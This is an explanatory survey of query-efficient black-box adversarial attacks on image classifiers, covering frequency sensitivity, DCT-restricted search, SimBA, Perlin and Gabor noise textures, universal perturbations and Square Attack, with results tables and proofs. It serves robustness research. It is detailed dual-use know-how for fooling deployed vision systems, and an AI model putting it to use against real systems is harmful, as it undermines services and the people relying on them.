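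The same LeNet architecture changed only 0.4% of its predictions on MNIST, even though the wave was three times as strong. VGG changed 72.2% of its predictions on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Convolution seems to make sensitivity to waves possible, while the training data largely determine whether a network has it. Tsuzuku and Sato suspected that networks learn MNIST's true signal better because the dataset is so uniform and easy. They also said that LeNet and DenseNet were more resistant because of max pooling. That explanation is doubtful, since VGG networks also use max pooling but were highly sensitive on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

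### Which frequencies are harmful?

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) independently made similar maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They added one wave at a time to the images, with a fixed L2 norm, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. Normally trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise added to the images made the networks for both datasets more resistant to high frequencies and less resistant to the lowest ones. Adversarial training, which is used to make models robust to attacks, had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

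Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data. They trained ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only the highest frequencies. These images looked almost blank to people, yet the classifiers labeled more than 50% of them correctly. Fine patterns evidently help to predict the label, so training does not discourage a network from using them unless it makes them unreliable, as adding noise to the images does. On this account, sensitivity to high frequencies comes from what the network learned, not from the convolution operation.

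Researchers often cite this work as evidence that networks are sensitive to high frequencies. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, cite it to justify one-pixel-wide stripes as a starting pattern. But Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that ImageNet networks are relatively resistant to high frequencies and most sensitive to low and middle ones. The two sets of maps are easy to confuse, because Tsuzuku and Sato put high frequencies at the centre and Yin and colleagues put them at the edge. The studies also differ in several other ways that could matter.

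Tsuzuku and Sato limited the infinity norm, while Yin and colleagues fixed the two norm. For a single smooth wave, one norm is nearly a constant multiple of the other, so the choice of norm cannot explain why the maps would have different shapes. The strength of the wave can, because a strong enough wave causes errors at almost any frequency, and the map then no longer shows which frequencies are worst. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues' two norm of 4 corresponds to a wave with a peak of at least 26/255, compared with Tsuzuku and Sato's 10/255. On ImageNet, the strengths were closer. Yin and colleagues' norm of 15.7 gives a peak of about 15/255 if it applies to the whole image, or 25/255 if it applies to each colour channel, compared with Tsuzuku and Sato's 20/255.

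The main ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues show only the central 63×63 frequencies out of 224×224, about 8% of the spectrum. They stop at 31 cycles across the image, or waves about seven pixels long, so "all but the lowest frequencies" in these maps means low to middle frequencies on the full scale. Their appendix shows the full spectrum for a much stronger wave, with a norm of 40, and the error is at least 95% in a large low-frequency area around the centre. The two groups largely agree on ImageNet.

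The finest wave on a CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles across its 32 pixels. On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, 16 cycles make a wave 14 pixels long, which is a fairly low frequency. A wave of the same size relative to the objects in the picture can therefore be a high frequency on CIFAR-10 and a low one on ImageNet. This fits Meunier and colleagues' finding that the best number of tiles stayed the same when the image size changed.

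The models are the least likely cause, since both groups tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Later measurements support this reading. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* applies the gradient measure described earlier to many networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each dataset. Normally trained ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies. Networks with the same ResNet-50 design were most sensitive to high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies when trained on SVHN. Adding single waves to the test images confirmed this difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Network design also mattered. Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than other ImageNet networks, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

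This measure somewhat overstates sensitivity to high frequencies because it totals power over rings around the zero frequency, and larger rings contain more frequencies. A gradient with equal power at every frequency would have its highest totals in the large rings. If the ring totals peak in the middle, the power of individual frequencies must peak at a lower frequency. The ImageNet results are therefore consistent with an attack that concentrates on low frequencies, while the CIFAR-10 results give little support for such an attack.

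### Searching only the low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, built such an attack from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT writes a d×d image as a sum of d² patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal cosine:

cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d].

Here i₁ and i₂ are the pixel's position, and j₁ and j₂ are the numbers of half-cycles in each direction. The attacker draws random strengths for the patterns with j₁ and j₂ below rd, sets all other strengths to zero and converts the result back to pixels. With r = 1/8, only 1/64 of the dimensions remain. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is 2,352 instead of 150,528.

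Guo, Frank and Weinberger reasoned that a network trained on photographs should respond most to low frequencies, because these carry most of what identifies an object. JPEG can discard much of the high-frequency content for the same reason. To test this, they added random noise of a fixed L2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked a ResNet-50 without any search. The noise succeeded most often near r = 1/8, where it contains only waves at least 16 pixels long, and least often at r = 1, which is ordinary noise. As with tiles, low-frequency noise beats ordinary noise, to first order, if the cosine similarity between the gradient and its low-frequency part exceeds r.

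Restricting an attack to a small set of patterns could also exclude the perturbations that work. A white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change still succeeded on every image at r = 1/8, although the L2 norm of the change was about 1.6 times as large as without the restriction. The success rate fell to 95.5% at r = 1/16 and 56% at r = 1/32.

They then added the restriction to two existing black-box attacks. For NES, in targeted attacks with r = 1/2, the median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. For the boundary attack, a decision-based method that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, the median fell from 4,020 to 1,128. However, the low-frequency version also used a fixed step size, which halved the number of queries per step, so the frequency restriction accounts for only part of this drop. The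 NES result is therefore a cleaner measure of the restriction's effect.

The benefit of restricting an attack to low frequencies does not come only from searching fewer dimensions. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted a gradient-based attack to equal-sized sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT patterns, and the low-frequency set always did best. Their largest low-frequency sets extend well into the middle of the spectrum, so this result does not conflict with a peak at middle frequencies.

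But on a normally trained network, the unrestricted attack beat all four restricted ones. Restricting the frequencies weakens an attacker who has the gradient, but it can be a net benefit to one who must search for it. Sharma and colleagues also found that people could see low-frequency changes of 16/255 but not unrestricted changes of the same infinity norm. A low-frequency attack that needs fewer queries at the same norm may therefore change the image more noticeably.

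### SimBA and its cosine version

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, tests one pattern at a time. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, start with an orthonormal set of patterns, meaning that all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a pattern q that the attack has not yet used.
2. Add εq to the image and submit it. Here ε is the step size, not the total budget.
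3. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change. Otherwise, submit the image with εq subtracted instead.
4. If that lowers the probability, keep it. If neither does, discard q.

The patterns can be single pixels or waves from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. When Guo and colleagues tested random patterns on a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the DCT patterns but only 73% of the pixels. The DCT patterns also lowered it more on average.

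The two versions use the same search, so comparing them comes close to an ablation of the feature bank. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Attack | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean two norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, DCT | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
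| Targeted, DCT | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

Compared with single pixels, cosine patterns cut the median number of queries by 38% in untargeted attacks and 31% in targeted ones, and they produced smaller perturbations. In targeted attacks, however, they raised the mean number of queries and failed on more images. Low frequencies work quickly on most images, but on a few the attack can't reach an adversarial example using them. On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, with targeted attacks averaging 322 queries with pixels and 353 with cosine patterns. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images. The high-frequency gradients of CIFAR-10 networks would have the same effect.

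### Why SimBA stops improving

The patterns are perpendicular, so each accepted step adds exactly ε² to the squared two norm of the perturbation, and after T accepted steps the norm is ε√T. With the default step of 0.2, an attack that limits the norm to 5 can accept at most 625 steps, however many queries it has left.

This makes every accepted step equally expensive, whether it lowered the probability a lot or hardly at all. SimBA accepts any improvement, so it spends much of its budget on weak patterns. If m is the average size of the slope along a pattern and ρ is the total budget, the first-order reduction in the loss is

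ε · T · m = ρ²m/ε, with T = ρ²/ε².

Halving the step size doubles what the attack can achieve within the budget but requires four times as many accepted steps. A better feature bank improves the result without the extra steps by raising m, which is how the DCT achieves more with a smaller perturbation.

SimBA also cannot undo its steps. A step that helped at first may later hinder the attack, because the gradient changes as the image changes. SimBA never reuses a pattern, and its patterns are orthogonal, so no later step can cancel the harmful one, which keeps using up the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave this as a reason for SimBA's poor efficiency, along with its small steps. Overlapping patterns such as freely placed squares avoid the problem because a later square can overwrite part of an earlier one.

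Their tests with a two-norm budget of 5 fit this explanation. Besides its failures on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 7.9% for VGG-16-BN, while Square Attack failed on 0.7% and 0.8%. SimBA-DCT's successful attacks took 582 and 452 queries on average, far below the limit of 10,000, so its failures seem to come from using up the two-norm budget rather than running out of queries.

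Later attacks keep the cosine patterns and change the search. *BlackboxBench* (2023) collects black-box attacks for comparison. It includes PPBA, which searches a low-frequency DCT subspace, and BABIES, which fits a quadratic curve to the loss to guide its changes. SimBA remains in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline with either pixels or DCT patterns.

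Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, looked for a set of perpendicular patterns that would work better than cosines. They collected gradients from a trained network over many images and extracted their principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation. They then ran SimBA with these patterns, the principal components of the images themselves, single pixels and the DCT. The image components beat single pixels, and the gradient components beat both. So the structure of natural images explains part of the advantage over pixels, and the network's gradients contain further useful information. A DCT with a well-chosen number of frequencies did as well as the gradient components, and sometimes slightly better. Lord and colleagues concluded that the DCT is probably about as good as any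 single fixed set of perpendicular patterns can be for this kind of search.

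## Perlin and Gabor noise

SimBA fools a network by adding up many cosine patterns. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González tried to fool networks with a single texture. They used procedural noise, a group of formulas that generate natural-looking textures for computer graphics.

The idea came from universal perturbations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one small, fixed perturbation can make a network misclassify most photographs, and often works on other networks too. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such perturbations by finding the input change that most alters a hidden layer's output. A small perturbation δ changes that output by about Jδ, where J,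 the Jacobian, contains the slope of every unit with respect to every pixel value. They maximised the total size of Jδ over 64 images while holding the infinity norm of δ at 10/255. Their best perturbations had fool ratios of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, and layers near the input tended to give better perturbations than layers near the output.

This calculation requires full access to the network. The resulting perturbations were textures of bands and edges, and Co and colleagues noticed that procedural noise looks much the same. If the noise also fooled the network, an attacker could generate effective perturbations from a formula, without that access.

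### Building the textures

Perlin noise starts from a grid of points laid over the image, each with a random direction. For each corner of the grid cell containing a pixel, the formula takes the inner product of the corner's direction with the offset from the corner to the pixel. It then blends the four results using the smooth weight s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t is the pixel's position within the cell. The result, p(x, y), rises and falls smoothly across the image.

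In one dimension, suppose two neighbouring grid points have slopes +1 and −1. Halfway between them, the left point contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the right point contributes −1 × −0.5 = 0.5, so their blend is also 0.5. The noise rises from 0 at the left point to 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the right point.

Co and colleagues add up several copies of this landscape and pass the sum through a sine:

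S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λₓ, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ_y), for n from 1 to Ω

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y)).

The wavelengths λₓ and λ_y set the grid spacing in each direction. The number of octaves, Ω, is the number of copies in the sum, each twice as fine as the one before. The sine turns the hills into bands, like contour lines on a map, and φ sets how many bands there are, so smooth noise can become finely striped. With φ = 4, the hill in the example produces two full light-and-dark cycles on the way up and two on the way down.

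Gabor noise is made of many copies of one small wave, scattered at random points. The wave fades out with distance from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp[−πσ²(x² + y²)] · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

Here σ controls the width of the fading window, λ is the distance from one band to the next, and ω is the direction of the wave. A fourth parameter, ξ, is the number of directions the texture combines. With ξ = 1 all the bands run the same way, and with ξ = 12 the texture looks similar in every direction. Co and colleagues then even out the contrast so that the bands alternate between the two ends of the allowed range across the whole image.

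Each family has only four parameters, compared with more than 100,000 pixel values in an ImageNet input.

### One texture on thousands of images

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 textures from each family with random parameters and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet images. The budget was 16/255, or about 0.063, somewhat more than the usual 0.05. Their baseline was 10,000 patterns that changed every pixel value by +16/255 or −16/255 at random.

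The universal evasion rate is the share of all images that the network labels wrongly once a given pattern is added. Unlike the fool ratio, it includes images that the network gets wrong even without the pattern. Inception v3 gets 22.3% of images wrong without a pattern. Its median evasion rate was 27.0% for random signs, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise, and the most effective Perlin pattern reached 73.2%.

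The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified. The third column uses one strong Perlin texture, the same for all five networks. The last three columns count an image if any pattern in the family caused the network to misclassify it.

| Network | No change | One Perlin texture | Any random signs | Any Gabor | Any Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
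| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% |

The textures did far better than random signs, even though the random-sign baseline had ten times as many patterns to try. They also did better than the random tiles of Meunier and colleagues, although the smaller budget in the tile experiment may explain part of that gap.

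Gabor textures worked better with wide bands, and the correlation between λ and the evasion rate was at least 0.52 on every network. Perlin textures worked better with thin bands on the four ordinary networks, but with wide bands on the adversarially trained one. Low frequencies were therefore not consistently more harmful across the two kinds of noise. Both kinds mostly fooled the networks on the same images. For each network, the correlation between an image's sensitivity to Gabor noise and its sensitivity to Perlin noise was between 0.89 and 0.92. Evidently, almost any strong texture changes the predicted label for some images, while almost none does for others.

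### Choosing the parameters

Because the attacker has only four numbers to choose, they can use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that does not scale well to a whole image. After each query, the method fits a statistical model that predicts the loss for every parameter setting and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. This version of the attack needs the class scores, while choosing parameters at random requires only the predicted label.

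The results below are for Inception v3, counting only images that the network originally classified correctly. The bandit attack is the version with tiles.

| Attack | Query limit | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Gabor, random parameters | 1,000 | 62.2 | 86.1% |
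| Gabor, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 10.9 | 83.6% |
| Bandits | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandits | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandits | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

Co and colleagues describe the Perlin attack as about 100 times more efficient than the bandit attack. That figure uses the bandit attack's mean query count at a limit of 10,000 queries, which includes hard images on which the Perlin attack never succeeds. At equal limits, the Perlin attack still succeeds more often, on 91.6% of images against 36.7% at 100 queries and 92.8% against 73.6% at 1,000. But the tenfold increase in queries raised its success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise family limits the success rate, since some images need a perturbation that no setting of its four parameters can produce. The bandit attack can find such perturbations with enough queries.

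The means are very low because many attacks can succeed on the first query. If images that were already misclassified stay misclassified, the median Perlin texture fools Inception v3 on about 46% of the remaining images. When the first texture fails, Bayesian optimisation finds a working one sooner than random parameters do, but it hardly increases the number of images on which the attack can succeed. For Gabor noise, it succeeded on slightly fewer images than random parameters did.

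Perlin noise also works for universal perturbations. Co and colleagues chose Perlin parameters using 50 images, and the resulting texture had an evasion rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test images. Only about 2% of random textures did as well.

### Perlin noise when the attacker sees only labels

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) uses Perlin noise to speed up the boundary attack. In each round, this decision-based attack takes a random sideways step from its current misclassified image, keeping the same distance from the original image, and then a small step closer. If the model still returns the wrong label, the attack keeps the new position. The standard boundary attack draws every value of the sideways step independently from a normal distribution. Brunner and colleagues instead draw a Perlin pattern, remove the part that points towards or away from the original image,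 and rescale the rest to the usual step length, which requires no other change to the search.

"Guessing Smart" tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 images and 15,000 queries each. An attack succeeded if it brought the L2 norm of the perturbation below 25.89, which corresponds to a change of 0.05 in every pixel value. Perlin noise alone raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. Concentrating the steps where the adversarial image differs most from the original raised it to 44% on its own, and using gradients from a second network raised it to 38%. All three together gave 85%.

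Brunner and colleagues ran an even simpler test in a 2018 competition, attacking the five most robust models with 1,000 queries per image. They guessed random perturbations and reduced the distance to the original image whenever one worked. The median L2 norm of the best perturbation was 11.15 with normal noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. The search was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of noise.

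Unlike Co and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues did not turn the smooth noise into bands. They wanted low frequencies, partly because many defences filter out fine noise, and they expected their patterns to behave much like the low-frequency cosine noise of Guo, Frank and Weinberger. Their results are therefore further evidence that low frequencies are effective, but do little to show whether networks have a particular weakness to textures.

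### The case for low-level features

In a companion study, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, looked at Gabor noise alone. They used 1,000 random textures whose bands all ran in one direction, with a budget of 12/255, and counted changed predictions instead of wrong labels. These are the median fool ratios:

| Network | Gabor noise | Random signs |
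|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random signs but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a network's sensitivity to Gabor noise does not depend only on how fragile it is in general. The width of the window and the direction of the bands made no visible difference. Co and colleagues found that the spacing of the bands had a weak effect on Inception v3 and no detectable effect on ResNet-50. The ten textures that worked best on VGG-19 were also among the more effective ones on ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

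Co and colleagues infer from the two studies that the textures exploit low-level features, such as edges and stripes, that networks use for all classes. Networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that look like Gabor waves, and perturbations computed from early layers look like Gabor noise. The textures also disrupted YOLO v3, an object detector with a different design and training set.

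The wrong labels also fit this account, because a texture that imitated one class should send most images to that class, and most textures did not. For about 90% of the Gabor textures, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of images, and for about 80% of the Perlin textures, it applied to at most 10%. A few textures do seem to work by resembling an object. Of the images misclassified because of one Gabor texture, 37.8% were labelled "window screen", and Perlin noise often produced the label "brain coral".

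### Does looking alike mean a common cause?

The visual argument is the weakest part of this case, because two perturbations can look alike for reasons that have little to do with how they fool a network. Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, worked out where the look comes from. In one version of Khrulkov and Oseledets' method, each step replaces the perturbation δ with

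sign(JᵀJδ).

For the first layer, J consists of the convolution M followed by the ReLU, which passes some units and blocks others. Each unit is open about equally often across many images, so the average of JᵀJ is close to c·MᵀM, where c is a constant. This is a convolution, apart from small errors at the border. The method therefore filters the pattern with fixed weights, takes the signs and repeats. The same kind of rule produces Turing patterns, the spots and stripes that Alan Turing proposed as a model of markings in nature. For deeper layers, the derivation also assumes that whether a unit is open is independent of which units are open in other layers, which is only roughly true.

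Two observations support the derivation. The pattern's features grew larger when Tursynbek and colleagues attacked deeper layers of VGG-19, as expected with more convolutions. Replacing the photographs with blank white images hardly changed the pattern or its fool ratio, so the look must come mainly from the network's weights and the repeated sign operation, although the weights come from training on photographs. The sign operation comes from the infinity-norm limit. Under a two-norm limit, the method would rescale the pattern instead, and repeated filtering would leave a single wave, as in the Fourier theory of Tsuzuku and Sato.

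Convolution gives a reason for the resemblance, but patterns with this look can differ in how much harm they do. Random Turing patterns with two parameters had fool ratios of 45% to 53% at a budget of 10/255. When Tursynbek and colleagues optimised the filter and the starting pattern for MobileNetV2, the ratio on that network rose from 53% to 91%. On Inception v3, the same optimised pattern had a ratio of only 35%, lower than that of a random pattern. Much of its strength therefore came from details that suited MobileNetV2's weights.

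Other universal perturbations seem to work differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the class scores for an image, a perturbation and their sum. With a targeted universal perturbation, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the image. The effect was weaker with untargeted perturbations. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) cut targeted universal perturbations into patches and found that the most effective patches looked most like the target class, with shapes such as birds' heads. They also report that even untargeted universal perturbations generally send most images to one class. Most procedural textures don't do this, so the low-level account may be right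 for these textures without explaining universal perturbations as a whole.

A texture doesn't have to look like a learned filter to be effective, either. In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) tried Worley noise, which shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest of a set of random points and looks like a sheet of cells rather than a learned filter. At a budget of 0.0465, the accuracy of Inception v3 was 58% with Gabor noise, 53% with Perlin noise and 32% with Worley noise. This is not a fair ranking of the families, because they used one fixed setting for Gabor noise and nearly fixed settings for Perlin noise.

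Their tests of defences separate the effect of convolution from that of training more directly. An ordinary ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 92% of images correctly with Gaussian noise, 63% with Perlin noise and 52% with Worley noise. A network adversarially trained with PGD classified between 85% and 87% correctly with all three. It also used convolutions, so convolution alone cannot make a network sensitive to these textures. The kind of adversarial training matters too. Co and colleagues tested a network trained against gradient-based attacks on several models, and it remained vulnerable to Perlin noise.

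## Square patches under the infinity norm

A procedural texture has so few parameters that an attacker cannot correct it in one part of the image without changing the rest. A fixed grid of tiles allows local corrections, but its boundaries may be in the wrong places. Square Attack avoids both problems by repainting one square at a time, anywhere in the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed a separate version for each of the two norms. The infinity-norm version is simpler and needs far fewer queries at the usual budgets.

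### One round of the attack

The attack is a random search that starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, with random signs. Each round then takes five steps:

1. Look up the side length h in a fixed schedule.
2. Pick a position for an h×h square, with equal odds for every position that fits inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, toss a coin between +2ε and −2ε, and add the result to every pixel of the square in that channel.
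4. Clip the total perturbation to the range from −ε to +ε, and the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Submit the image. Keep the square if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous image.

Three independent signs give eight possible colours. A 50-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, so the first round chooses among 245,000 candidates. Choosing each position with equal odds covers central pixels more often than pixels near the edges, because a pixel near the centre lies inside 2,500 of these squares and a corner pixel lies inside only one.

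The attack adds 2ε instead of ε so that clipping makes the perturbation uniform across the square. Suppose that five neighbouring pixels in the red channel have the perturbations −ε, +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε, and that the attack adds 2ε to the middle three. They become 3ε, 3ε and ε, and clipping leaves all three at +ε. The same happens with any starting pattern, because every allowed value is at least −ε and adding 2ε brings it to at least +ε. The total perturbation therefore stays at a corner of the infinity-norm box, except where a pixel is nearly black or white.

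Clipping also means that a candidate often changes less than a full square, because pixels that already have the drawn value stay the same. On the starting stripes, a square changes about half of the values it covers. When a small square falls inside a larger area of one colour, there is a one-in-eight chance that the drawn colour matches the colour already there, which wastes the query.

### The size schedule

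The schedule sets p, the share of the image's pixels that the square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the side is the whole number closest to w√p. On ImageNet, p starts at 0.05, and the attack halves it eight times over 10,000 queries. With a different query limit, the attack stretches or compresses the schedule to fit. These are the sides for a 224-pixel image:

| Rounds | Share of pixels | Side in pixels |
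|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5% | 50 |
| 11–50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 51–200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 201–1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the shrinking squares to the shrinking step size in gradient-based optimisation. At first the pattern is random, and repainting a large area has a good chance of improving it. After many successful rounds, a large square would wipe out too many changes that had helped. Most attacks end before the squares become small. On ResNet-50, the median attack ends after 11 queries, when the square's side has only just fallen to 35 pixels.

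The torchattacks library differs slightly from this schedule. It halves p once more, after 500 rounds, so the side falls from 18 to 13 at that point and ends at 2. This change affects only images that need more than 500 queries. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) also lists the extra halving among the original settings.

The exact timing of the halvings matters little. Wang tested two other schedules. Moving most of the halvings into the first few hundred rounds raised the mean from 218 to 272 queries on Inception v3 and from 78 to 92 on ResNet-50. Shifting each halving slightly gave means of 236 and 74, respectively.

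The starting value of p has a larger effect, but the attack works across a wide range. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values between 0.0125 and 0.4 on ResNet-50, which correspond to first squares between 25 and 142 pixels wide. The attack never failed, and the mean stayed below 140 queries and the median below 20. The default in torchattacks is 0.8, which gives a first square 200 pixels wide, larger than any they tested. A different p might explain part of the gap between the 73 queries in the original test on ResNet-50 and the 134 that Javeri and colleagues needed.

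### Counting filter windows

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a geometric reason for using squares. The attacker does not know the first layer's filter weights, but does know that each filter covers a small s×s-pixel window. If the perturbation changes each pixel by at most ε, it can shift a filter's response by at most ε times the summed magnitudes of its weights over the changed pixels. This limit is highest when the whole window lies inside the changed area. They therefore asked which shape contains the most windows for a given number of changed pixels.

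A rectangle of a×b pixels contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) windows, as long as neither side is shorter than s. With 36 changed pixels and 3×3 filters, the counts are:

| Shape | Windows wholly inside |
|---|---|
| 6×6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4×9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3×12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 2×18 | 0 |

Proposition 3 of the paper states that no other shape built from whole pixels beats the square. If the area k is not a square number, the best shape is as close to a square as possible. With a = ⌊√k⌋, b = ⌊k/a⌋ and r = k − ab leftover pixels, it contains

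(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0)

windows. For 40 pixels this is a 6×6 square with four more pixels along one side, which contains 16 + 2 = 18.

The proof starts with a single window and adds pixels to it. A shape that grows in only one direction needs 3 × 6 = 18 pixels to contain four 3×3 windows, while a 4×4 square needs 16. Each new row adds the most windows when it is placed along the longer side, which keeps the two sides nearly equal.

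The proposition sets an upper limit on the first layer's responses, and a one-coloured square reaches that limit only if all the weights in the filter have the same sign. The vertical-edge filter from the first section responds only along the left and right sides of such a square, so its total response depends on the height of the shape rather than the number of windows inside. For any rectangle at least two pixels wide, the magnitudes of the filter's responses sum to 12ε times the height. The total is 72ε for the 6×6 square, 216ε for an upright strip 18 pixels tall and 2 wide, and 24ε for the same strip on its side. The strip averages 120ε over the two orientations, so it disturbs the edge filter more than the square does.

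The counts are also nearly equal at the sizes the attack uses most. A 50×50 square contains 2,304 windows of 3×3 pixels, and a 25×100 rectangle contains 2,254, about 2% fewer. Shape matters more for units in deeper layers, which respond to larger parts of the image. For windows of 31×31 pixels, the same square contains 400 and the rectangle contains none. But the signal reaches those deeper units through several nonlinear layers, which the proof does not cover.

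Even a large change in the first layer may leave the loss unchanged or raise the score of the correct class. The proposition is therefore a reason to try squares, but it can't be used to predict how many queries they save. It is a stronger reason to avoid scattered pixels than to avoid rectangles. If the attacker changes 5% of the pixels at random, a 3×3 window contains 0.45 changed pixels on average and almost never contains nine.

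### Why each channel has one sign

The argument for changing all pixels in a square in the same direction rests on the smoothness of the gradient, which Ilyas and colleagues had measured. Let v be the gradient for one colour channel of an image w pixels wide. Suppose the image divides into h×h-pixel blocks and all entries of v within a block have the same sign. The attacker picks a block at random and changes every pixel in it by 2ε, either all up or all down.

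If the whole block gets one random sign, the effects of its pixels all add up. The inner product with the gradient then has an average magnitude of

2ε · (h²/w²) · ‖v‖₁,

where ‖v‖₁, the one norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. If each pixel gets its own random sign, many of the effects cancel, and the average magnitude is at most

2ε · (h/w) · ‖v‖₂,

where ‖v‖₂ is the two norm. When every slope is +1 or −1, the one norm is w² and the two norm is w, so the averages are 2εh² and at most 2εh. For a 50-pixel block, that is 5,000ε against at most 100ε.

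Real gradients are much less regular. A 50-pixel square on a photograph usually covers both positive and negative gradients, whose effects partly cancel. In the ablation below, using the same sign across the square halves the mean number of queries, which is a large reduction but far less than a factor of 50.

In the ablation, separate signs for the three color channels were clearly better than a shared sign, although the same reasoning could justify sharing one. If the slopes for red, green and blue were equal, a shared sign would give an inner product of magnitude 3 at each pixel, while independent signs would give 1.5 on average. But a shared sign can only make a square lighter or darker, so the attacker cannot use it to push red up and blue down at the same place.

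### A convergence theorem for a different attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that random search converges under certain conditions. They considered a smooth loss g without any budget, and candidates δ that average to zero. The candidates must also satisfy

E‖δ‖² ≤ Aγ² and E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ Bγ‖v‖ for every direction v.

Here E is the average over random draws, ‖·‖ is the two norm, γ is the step size, and A and B are positive constants. The first condition limits the size of the candidates. The second guarantees that a candidate is, on average, somewhat aligned with the gradient, whatever the gradient is.

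The proof follows the change in the loss over one round. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so a candidate changes the loss by at most ⟨∇g, δ⟩ + (L/2)‖δ‖². The search rejects any candidate that raises the loss. As in the first section, the expected gain is therefore half the average magnitude of the inner product, less an allowance for curvature. On average, the change in the loss per round is at most

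−(Bγ/2)‖∇g‖ + (LA/2)γ².

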